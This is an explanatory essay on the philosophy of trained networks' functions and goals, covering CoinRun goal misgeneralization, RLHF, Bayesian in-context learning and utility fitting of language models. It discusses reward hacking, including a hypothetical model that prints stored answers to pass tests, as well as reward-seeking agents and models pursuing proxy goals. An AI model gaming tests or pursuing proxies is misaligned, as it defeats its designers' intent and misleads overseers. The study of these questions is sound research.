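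1. A thing's function is the effect for which it was selected or retained.
2. Training retains changes to a network's parameters because they lower the loss.
3. The network's function is therefore to lower the loss, or to do whatever lowered it.

If the argument works, some of a network's outputs are errors regardless of what anyone wants from the network. The first premise is a slightly broadened selected-effect theory of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who explain mental content by functions usually accept that those functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process". The second premise is that training is such a process.

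### One network and no rivals

Most training uses gradient descent. This algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a network's only parameter is *k*, the number by which it multiplies each measured speed. In clear air, the slope of its average squared error, 4(1 − *k*)² + 4*k*², is 16*k* − 8. Each training step replaces *k* with

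*k* − η(16*k* − 8),

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. If η is 0.01, *k* goes from 1 to 0.92, then to about 0.85, and after 20 steps it is about 0.515. The ideal is 0.5.

Natural selection requires animals with different values of *k*, but training has only one network, and the algorithm calculates which way to move without trying alternatives. It also doesn't check whether a step lowered the error. If η is 0.13, the first step takes *k* to −0.04 and raises the error from 4 to 4.33, but the algorithm keeps the change. The second premise is therefore not literally true, since gradient descent makes changes because they are predicted to lower the loss, not because they have already lowered it.

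Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for improvements to build up, but not a population or reproduction. Arthur thinks gradient descent meets these conditions because each step normally uses a random sample of the data, steps get smaller near the optimum, and a low learning rate keeps each state close to the last. In the example, a step with η at 0.01 moves *k* by 0.08 when *k* is 1, but by 0.016 when *k* is 0.6.

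The obvious objection is that the gradient of the loss directs the variation in training. Arthur replies that selective breeding is biased too. The comparison isn't exact, because breeders choose which animals mate but can't choose which mutations occur. Parameters can also persist for reasons unrelated to success. If a unit in the network outputs zero for every example, gradient descent may not change its incoming weights, however high the loss is.

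*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the missing rivals inside the network. The network's random starting weights supply the variation, and gradient descent strengthens useful patterns while weakening others. This resembles Garson's account of competing brain connections. If two weights could supply the same useful signal, growth in one reduces the remaining error and so the pressure on the other to grow.

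The argument can work without rivals, however. Training moved *k* close to 0.5 because values near 0.5 give a low error, and it would have moved *k* to 0.7 if that had given the lowest error. Cummins's objection that natural selection can't rewrite a genetic plan does not apply to training, because gradient descent does rewrite the parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that on some prominent theories learning is enough to confer the functions that matter for representation, without selection. The second premise should therefore be that training gives a network its parameters because of their effect on the loss.

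Engineers also select networks in the ordinary sense. They often save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, or train several networks from different random starts, and keep the best. Suppose ten networks reach the same training loss and a company releases the one that answers medical questions best. That skill explains why the company chose that network, but not how the network acquired the skill. Arthur would compare the choice to sieving beads by size, which makes no new beads.

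### An agent that ran past the coin

The second version of the conclusion is better. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to help animals reproduce, and a network's function would likewise be whatever it did that lowered the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) applies this idea to configurations of weights within a network, whose functions depend on their role in minimizing the loss during training.

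However, several descriptions can fit what lowered the loss. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent could miss the coin and go to the end of the level instead.

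During training, the agent learned behavior that one could describe as reaching the coin, reaching the right end, ending the episode or earning 10 points. In the training levels, an agent that did any one of these did them all.

Asking what would have happened under other conditions rules out the description that the network is for reaching the right end. Without the coin, reaching the right end would have earned nothing, while a coin anywhere else would still have earned 10 points. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behavior that produced it. By this criterion, the agent fails when it runs past the coin. But the criterion doesn't separate reaching the coin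 from earning points, because the coin produced the points and the points changed the parameters.

The criterion also doesn't predict what the agent will do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of a level. But when the coins in training were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to go to coins anywhere. Both agents earned points only for coins, so by this criterion both have the function of collecting them, despite their different behavior.

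More training of the same kind does not always help. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Another agent continued to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It received no information about reward in those levels, but it learned to go to the coin. Rewards were therefore not the only part of its history that affected which goal it pursued.

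### Two rounds of training

Language models raise a further problem, because most of them go through more than one kind of training. In pretraining, a model takes part of a text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores the second network gives its answers.

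Williams argues that pretraining and RLHF give a model different functions. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has correctly predicted the most likely next word but has given a false answer. Pretraining favors likely words whether or not they make the sentence true, so for a model with no further training, "Warsaw" is a success. In RLHF, raters prefer answers partly for being true, so a model can acquire the function of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" would be an error.

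But the raters may not have heard about Kraków either. If they hadn't, RLHF would have favored "Warsaw", and if they had wrongly believed the capital was Gdańsk, it would have favored "Gdańsk".

| Proposed function | Verdict on "Warsaw" |
|---|---|
| Predict the likeliest next word | Success |
| Give answers that raters approve of | Success, until the raters hear the news |
| Give true answers | Error |

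The test that favored the coin over the right end also favors approval over truth here. One could object that raters usually approve of answers because they are true, so truth is part of the explanation. This objection is strong when raters check facts carefully, but not when they share a misconception.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection. A frog whose eye misses flies goes hungry, whereas a language model's training gets its connection to the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already observed that people depend on one another similarly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them of it. This is a good defense of the claim that words can connect a model to the world, but it doesn't show that RLHF selects for truth rather than approval.

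Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the functions from the two stages of training as layers. A chatbot's proximate function is to predict the next token, and by doing so it serves ultimate functions such as stating facts. But the Warsaw example shows that these functions can conflict. If only recent selection determines function, as Godfrey-Smith proposed for penguins' wings, the later training takes priority. It is then unclear what function to assign to the parts that pretraining formed and RLHF hardly changed.

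Pretraining alone might sometimes give a network a function that concerns more than text. A network trained only on written moves from the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, which it used to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the network acquired the function of predicting legal moves in this way. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that RLHF makes such functions plausible but finds them harder to identify in ordinary pretraining, where the task is usually just to predict missing words.

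### What the parts do and what they represent

Even if the whole model's function is to predict likely words, its parts may do something else. Williams imagines a model that first works out the true capital of a country and then adjusts the answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Another model might have the same overall function and give the same answers, but rely only on which words usually appear together.

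Researchers can look for such parts directly. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model answered "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its internal state for "Poland". When they added the same list to the state for "China", the model could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. But it does show one contribution that a part of the model makes, and that contribution is a causal-role function.

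To show that a part's role in the network is also its selected-effect function, researchers would need evidence that the part developed because it lowered the loss. Networks offer better evidence of this than animals do. If engineers have saved enough checkpoints, they can disable the part in each one and measure how much the loss increases. They can also repeat the training with different data, which nobody can do with the evolution of frogs.

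What a part of the network represents is a separate question. The numbers that lead from "Poland" to "Warsaw" might represent a relation between countries and cities, or only a relation between words. Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal states to match either the real relation or the pattern in the text, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. A country like Australia would be a useful test case, because people may mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

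In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues shifted a model's internal state for a city away from the city's true location, and the model became worse at naming the country. But they didn't test a rival pattern based only on words. Williams adds that their models had only been pretrained, so the researchers should have scored the answers by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. That criticism holds only if pretraining sets the standard for judging the model. A geographer who wants to know whether the model contains a map has good reason to score it against the real locations.

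Other philosophers with similar theories reach different conclusions about content. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that the lists of numbers one algorithm uses to stand for words describe the contexts in which those words appear. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that some of a model's representations match no human concepts, because its training differs so much from human learning. They also ask what does the representing when a program combines a language model with memory and tools, since the model, the whole program and a planning component could each have a different history.

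### When designers reward the wrong thing

Designers can also want something other than what they reward. Suppose engineers want a model to write working programs, but reward it whenever its code passes a fixed set of tests. The model learns to store the expected answers to those tests and print them. If the history of its rewards determines its function, the model has performed that function perfectly, even though it has failed to do what the engineers intended.

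*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that people's intentions determine what a system is for. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" whenever people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its only training was to predict text.

The philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque network can't get functions from intentions, because the engineers don't know what the components do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so forming plates was the minerals' function. Likewise, the function of a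 network's component is whatever it does that helps the network serve its purpose.

This account suits interpretability research, in which people examine a network's internal workings, often to find out why it fails at tasks they care about now. It also explains why printing stored answers is a failure. But it doesn't easily explain how a component can be broken. If a component has a function only because it contributes, one that never contributes has no function and so can't malfunction. Cummins's account has the same problem with a diseased heart. The account can more easily handle a component that usually contributes but sometimes fails.

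Including every user's purpose also produces too many functions. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters, writing them becomes one of its functions, and refusing to write them becomes a failure. Intentions also don't explain why the CoinRun agent runs to the right. Its designers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. To explain its behavior, we need to know where the coins were during training.

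### The same weights by chance

Suppose someone sets a network's parameters at random and, as with Swampman, happens to produce an exact copy of a trained network. The two networks give the same output for every input, but on the selected-effect theory only the trained one has a function. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) explains that standard teleosemantic theories make a state's content depend on its history. On these theories, the random network would also represent nothing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts such theories to AI, calls this consequence for a creature without a history "an arguably bad result".

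For a large network, the coincidence is practically impossible. Arthur gives the example of a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who tried a random combination every second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right one, but someone who could keep each correct letter once it was found would need about 10 minutes. A modern language model can have more than 100 billion parameters, so a working one was almost certainly trained.

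A random choice of parameters can easily produce the ideal speed estimator when the network is tiny. If *k* can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, this happens one time in 11. If someone finds that this network works and keeps it for that reason, they have selected it, which gives it a history. Copying a trained network's file is a different case, since the copy has its parameters because of what they did in the original.

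The deployment account can accommodate a random network, because the network acquires a function as soon as someone puts it to use. Chance also doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to know what the network will do, since a random duplicate of a trained network will run past coins if the trained one does.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart doesn't want to. Even an agent whose function is to earn reward could be pursuing something else.

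Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues. A simple example shows how. Suppose an agent goes right with probability *p*, and its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A standard learning rule, REINFORCE, says that after the agent goes right, this parameter should increase by

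learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.5, a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter rises from 0 to 0.5, and *p* rises to 0.62. The agent now goes right more often, but its single parameter contains no representation of reward. The reward was a number in the equation that changed the agent, and the agent never had to detect or value it.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner expected that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not generally become reward optimizers. Points shaped the CoinRun agent's behavior, but it learned to go right even when that earned no points, which illustrates part of Turner's argument.

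The argument shows that reward need not become the agent's goal, but not that it won't. An agent that did pursue reward would also have earned it in training, and the learning rule would have strengthened that tendency just as readily. We therefore can't tell from the training record alone which kind of agent emerged.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust how likely each action is without using a model to predict its results. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of other algorithms, and asks for proofs. The clearest case is an agent that contains the reward function and plans with it, so that maximizing predicted reward is part of how it chooses actions. In CoinRun, such an agent could predict that the coin will earn 10 points and that reaching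 the right end will earn nothing, and so go to the coin wherever it is.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success used to train it. When training stops before deployment, only the first kind of goal continues to guide the agent. People keep learning, so both kinds operate in them at once, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Language models complicate Turner's original argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Early in training, the CoinRun agent had no concept of points for the learning rule to strengthen, but a language model may already have one. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than it seemed in 2022. If a model prints stored answers to pass a test, that is still not clear evidence that it is pursuing reward, since it might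 instead be trying to pass the test or repeating what worked before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need situations in which each predicts different behavior.

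## Predicting trained networks from the task they were trained on

The record of a network's training may help researchers predict what the network will do, even though it doesn't establish what the network is pursuing. When theorists apply rational analysis to people, they often have to guess at the goal and the environment, as Oaksford and Chater did with the four-card selection task. But a network's engineers wrote its loss function and may have kept every training example.

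Keller and Eisenmann (2026) add in *Understanding Large Language Models* that engineers also understand the hardware and can write out the algorithm as a series of matrix multiplications. They report that researchers still fail to predict many abilities of language models from the objective, the data and the architecture.

### Where choice returns

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues applied Anderson's method to language models. They treated a network's training task as the goal, its training data as the environment, and its architecture as the computational limits. These are easier to establish than their human counterparts, but specifying them still involves choices.

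| Input to the analysis | What engineers can know | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The loss at each stage of training | Which stages to count |
| Environment | The training examples | Whether the network adapted to those examples or to the wider source they came from |
| Limits | The architecture and the number of parameters | Which functions such a network learns easily, and how quickly |

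McCoy and colleagues analyzed only next-word prediction on Internet text. They left out the later stage that trains models to follow instructions, conjecturing that it matters less because it is much shorter.

The word "goal" can mean different things even within one paper. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) describe the computational-level goal of a game-playing network as maximizing reward, which is its training objective. For a hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, they describe the goal as improving patient outcomes. A network could predict deterioration very accurately without improving outcomes if its warnings came too late for doctors to act.

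### Ciphers and probable sentences

McCoy and colleagues derived one of their main predictions from Bayes' rule. A next-word predictor should favor the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

In the cipher rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message, so the likelihood of the message is 0 under every other sentence, and the prior probability of the sentence shouldn't matter. But a network is unlikely to have learned the likelihoods exactly. Suppose it assigns the message a likelihood of 0.95 under the right sentence and 0.001 under a similar but wrong one. The odds are then 950 to 1 in favor of the right sentence if the two are equally common in English, but more than 10 to 1 in favor of the wrong one if it is 10,000 times as common. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates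 a prior and a likelihood, so theirs is an as-if reading.

To test this and related predictions, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven kinds of task. For some tasks, they took 100 sentences like "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" from a news service. They made these less probable by replacing words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then even less probable by shuffling the words. GPT-4 did worse with improbable text and with rare versions of a task.

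| Task for GPT-4 | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |

The results could have contradicted the prediction, so this was a real test of it, though not of whether GPT-4 is optimal. If a web page contains a coded message followed by its solution, the best way to predict the solution is to decode the message correctly, so an ideal next-word predictor would make no such errors. The errors come from imperfect learning, and the training task predicts only which cases will be harder.

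Other explanations also predict this pattern. People reading a smudged note guess probable words too, and Griffiths and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that people, like language models, let knowledge of the world interfere with judgments of logical validity. Most learners do better at tasks they have practiced more. The experiments show that the models relied on the statistics of text, but they don't show that next-word prediction was the reason. Researchers could test this by training similar networks on the same text with a different objective.

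McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in text before answering. Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on improbable ones. Rare versions of tasks caused much less trouble. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second. Differences in accuracy returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

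McCoy and colleagues concluded that an analysis must include every kind of training a system has had. That is sensible, but it makes the analysis harder to refute. If the effect of probability had disappeared, they could have credited the training in reasoning. To rule out either result, they would have needed to predict how much each stage of training contributes.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and o1, so these scores can't be used to estimate how often current models fail at ciphers. Researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the bias persists. They would need to count tokens as well as errors, because accuracy can't reveal the bias in a model that decodes every message correctly.

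### When researchers can calculate the optimum

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues could predict the direction of errors but not their size. For small artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the optimum and compare a network with it directly.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, predicted the behavior of meta-trained networks from the tasks they were trained on. In meta-training, a network practices on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each episode might involve a new coin, with its chance of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network sees one toss at a time and predicts the next. Its weights stay fixed during the episode, so it can adapt only through its memory of earlier tosses.

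The choice of coins acts as the prior. Among all episodes that begin with heads, tails, heads, 60% continue with heads. The prediction with the lowest average log loss is therefore 60%, which is also what Bayes' rule gives:

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) = 3/5.

The network doesn't need to know the rule, because training penalizes any other answer.

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks, with episodes of 20 steps. Ten of the tasks involved prediction, and in the other four an agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same solution.

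They also compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal agents. They could translate a network's states into the optimal agent's states and still get nearly the same outputs, but the reverse translation sometimes failed. An optimal agent needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put it in the same state. A network may end up in a different state after each order, in which case one optimal state corresponds to two network states.

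This is stronger evidence than a match between human behavior and a Bayesian model usually provides, because the researchers fixed the prior, likelihood and loss before training. But they chose tasks simple enough to solve exactly. They caution that the result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal solution and on training reaching it, and either condition may fail in harder tasks.

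### Inferring the task from a prompt

Language models can also adapt without changing their weights. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model may complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Researchers call this in-context learning and disagree about whether it is Bayesian inference.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and predicting the next word requires working out which concept applies. The model infers the concept behind a prompt in the same way. If "nationality" and "occupation" concepts start at even odds, and each example in the prompt is three times as probable under "nationality", five examples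 raise the odds for nationality to 243 to 1.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt might, and such jumps could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure.

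The proof assumes that the network has learned its training distribution exactly, so it describes an ideal predictor. Xie and colleagues also trained real networks on artificial documents, and these networks learned from prompts. But larger networks learned from prompts better than smaller ones, even when their training losses were the same. How well a network predicts its training data therefore doesn't determine what it will do with a prompt.

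### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the Bayesian account on data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. The test relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't learn anything about the coin by imagining more tosses.

Suppose 15 of 50 tosses were heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 16/52, or 0.308, on the next toss. If the Bayesian imagines that toss and treats it as real, the probability rises to 0.321 after heads and falls to 0.302 after tails. The average is

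0.308 × 0.321 + 0.692 × 0.302 = 0.308,

so the prediction hasn't changed on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A model that moved to 0.40 after heads and 0.30 after tails would average 0.33, and would have talked itself into expecting more heads.

One version of the test works as follows:

1. Generate 50 zeros and ones with a fixed probability of a one, such as 0.3, and put them in a prompt.
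2. Have the language model continue the list with 25 values, each of which becomes part of the prompt for the next.
3. Produce many such continuations from the same 50 values.
4. Check whether the average value drifts between the beginning and end of the continuations. Also check whether differences between later values depend on earlier ones.
5. Run the same procedure on a Bayesian model, to see how much variation to expect by chance.

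With 25 new values, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 did not when the probability was 0.3 or 0.5. Failures were more common with 100 new values. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

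The failures on long lists are the weakest evidence, since occasional lapses accumulate. With a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they kept most lists short and removed outliers.

The test is also hard to use for judging whether a model is optimal for its training data, because order matters in most text, though not in coin tosses. A list of zeros and ones on the Internet might come from a computer file, or from a person trying to look random. An ideal predictor of Internet text could allow for these possibilities and might therefore fail the test. Failing shows that a model doesn't treat the list as independent draws from one source, but not that it predicts its training text badly. Passing shows even less about accuracy, since a model that always gave heads a probability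 of 0.5 would pass.

More recent work also separates the martingale property from the assumption that order doesn't matter. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property over a model's own successive answers and uses it to measure the model's uncertainty.

### The cost of being sensitive to order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples can change their predictions. They measure how much worse the models predict than a Bayesian would, after mixing a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities. After 256 zeros and ones, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. By comparison, the loss when predicting a fair coin is 1 bit per toss.

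These penalties are small, but 256 examples are too many for a good test of whether a model is Bayesian. If 77 of the values were ones, their Bayesian model would predict a one with probability 0.3016, while the observed frequency would be 0.3008. These two numbers are much closer to each other than the language model's prediction typically is to either. Short lists are more informative. If the only example is a one, the observed frequency is 100%, while the Bayesian prediction is 75%. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, and that the difference was largest when there were few examples.

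A small average loss can also hide a large effect of order. Suppose the right probability is 0.5, but a model gives 0.4 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 in another. Each answer adds only 0.029 bits to the average loss. That may not matter to someone compressing a file, but Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that uses a model to fill in missing patients halfway through a trial. The order in which the company filled them in could affect whether it stopped the trial. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because one rejects exact Bayesian inference and the other defends approximately Bayesian predictions.

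### Old urns and new urns

Whether in-context learning is optimal also depends on which distribution the network should have learned. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on three kinds of task. In one, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. The researchers randomly generated a fixed set of urns and trained the network only on those.

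Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and a network sees 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. A *memorizing* predictor, whose prior covers only the training urns, becomes almost certain that the balls came from the first urn and gives red a probability of 80%. A *generalizing* predictor, whose prior covers all the urns the researchers might have generated, gives red a probability of 61/102, or about 60%. The memorizing predictor is optimal for the training urns and the generalizing one for new urns. Some earlier researchers called generalizing networks "non-Bayesian" because they weren't optimal for the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions a network is Bayesian.

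Their networks behaved like one predictor or the other, depending on the number of training tasks and the amount of training. With a moderate number of tasks, a network often generalized at first and memorized later. To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a choice between the two predictors:

log odds of memorizing = γ × *N*^(1 − α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty.

Here *N* is the amount of training, and the loss advantage is how much better memorizing predicts the training data than generalizing does. Memorizing also requires a longer description, and the penalty reflects the extra length, which they estimated with file-compression programs. Early in training the penalty is larger than the loss advantage, so the network generalizes. As *N* grows, the loss advantage can exceed the penalty.

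They fitted three numbers (α, γ and one that sets the size of the penalty) to the networks' predictions. The model also worked in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. Across many variations, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the regression task. It also predicted that the time before memorizing takes over should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple that time even if the loss advantage stayed the same. The networks showed this faster growth, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

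This is good evidence for the model as a description, but weaker evidence that the networks are *optimal*. A Bayesian would count every independent training sequence in full, so the evidence for memorizing would grow in proportion to *N*, not *N*^(1 − α). The slower growth resembles the conservatism of people who revise their beliefs too little. Wurgaft and colleagues treat this slow learning as one of the network's limits, but they estimated the exponent from the behavior they wanted to explain.

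Two predictors won't always be enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that first learned to use examples in the prompt and later settled on a hybrid of that strategy and stored knowledge. The first strategy and the hybrid partly helped each other develop. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, where researchers have far less control over the training data.

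### Optimal in training and useful in practice

The claim that a network approximates the optimum for its training task is refutable if researchers specify the task, the data distribution, the stage of training and the network's limits without using the behavior they want to explain. They also need to say how close counts as approximate. Mikulik and colleagues' coin-tossing networks could have failed such a test by predicting 70% after heads, tails, heads. In the urn example, a prediction of 60% would count against optimality for the two training urns, and 80% would count against it for new urns. But if researchers can choose the distribution after seeing the network's answer, they can call either prediction optimal.

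Passing the test wouldn't show that the network does what its users need. Someone with a new urn that is 60% red has no use for a prediction of 80%, even if 80% is exactly right for the training urns. Likewise, a person decoding a message wants the sentence the sender wrote, even if it is an unlikely one.

The loss function may be wrong for the users too. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that standard Bayes-optimal agents maximize only the average reward. Such an agent would choose an even chance of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5, over a guaranteed 4. If a reward of 0 meant a crashed vehicle, its owner would want the guaranteed 4. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge, but the owner still has to decide how cautious the agent should be.

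## Ascribing objectives to AI systems from what they do

A network trained on two urns can be right to predict 80% red for those urns and still fail a user who brings a new urn. Whether it has met its objective depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word in four ways. The table illustrates them with a model that writes programs.

| Sense | Example | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective: what the makers want | Programs that do what the user needs | Normative |
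| Training objective: the loss or reward that adjusts the parameters | One point for each program that passes a set of tests | Descriptive, unless training also fixes what the model is for |
| Represented goal: an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the model toward it | Possibly passing the tests, possibly helping the user | Descriptive, on a realist reading |
| Ascribed objective: the goal that best predicts the behavior | Whichever goal best predicts the programs it writes | Descriptive, on an as-if reading |

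For the CoinRun agent, "go to the right end" predicted its movements better than the intended and rewarded goal of collecting coins. The better prediction didn't show whether anything inside the agent represented the right end.

An ascribed objective can still provide a limited standard. If we ascribe the goal of winning to a chess player, a move that loses the queen is a mistake relative to that goal, but we can't infer from this whether the player ought to want to win.

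Any behavior is optimal under some utility function, so a method for ascribing objectives has to restrict the goals it can ascribe. It also has to allow for the result that no goal fits.

### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

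In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. A language model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. Real choices could easily break this pattern.

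The fit isn't trivial, because the formula assigns utilities to outcomes rather than to answers. It has only two adjustable numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back, and found that larger models gave higher accuracy. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about utilities derived from token probabilities. A transformer assigns a score to every token, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that these scores behave like stable preferences.

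The fitted utilities also had some success in predicting answers to open-ended questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked which painting to save from a museum fire, for instance, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Simple formulas could also recover the utilities from the larger models' internal states almost as accurately as the direct fit. This is some evidence that the models represent goals, though an internal state can carry information about a preference without affecting what the model does.

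The figures that Mazeika and colleagues derived from the utilities need more care. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is

exp(difference in *b* / *a*).

A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of 10 when *a* is 1, and a difference of 0.23 gives the same rate when *a* is 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to the number of lives.

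Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such utilities predict anything beyond choices. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promise.

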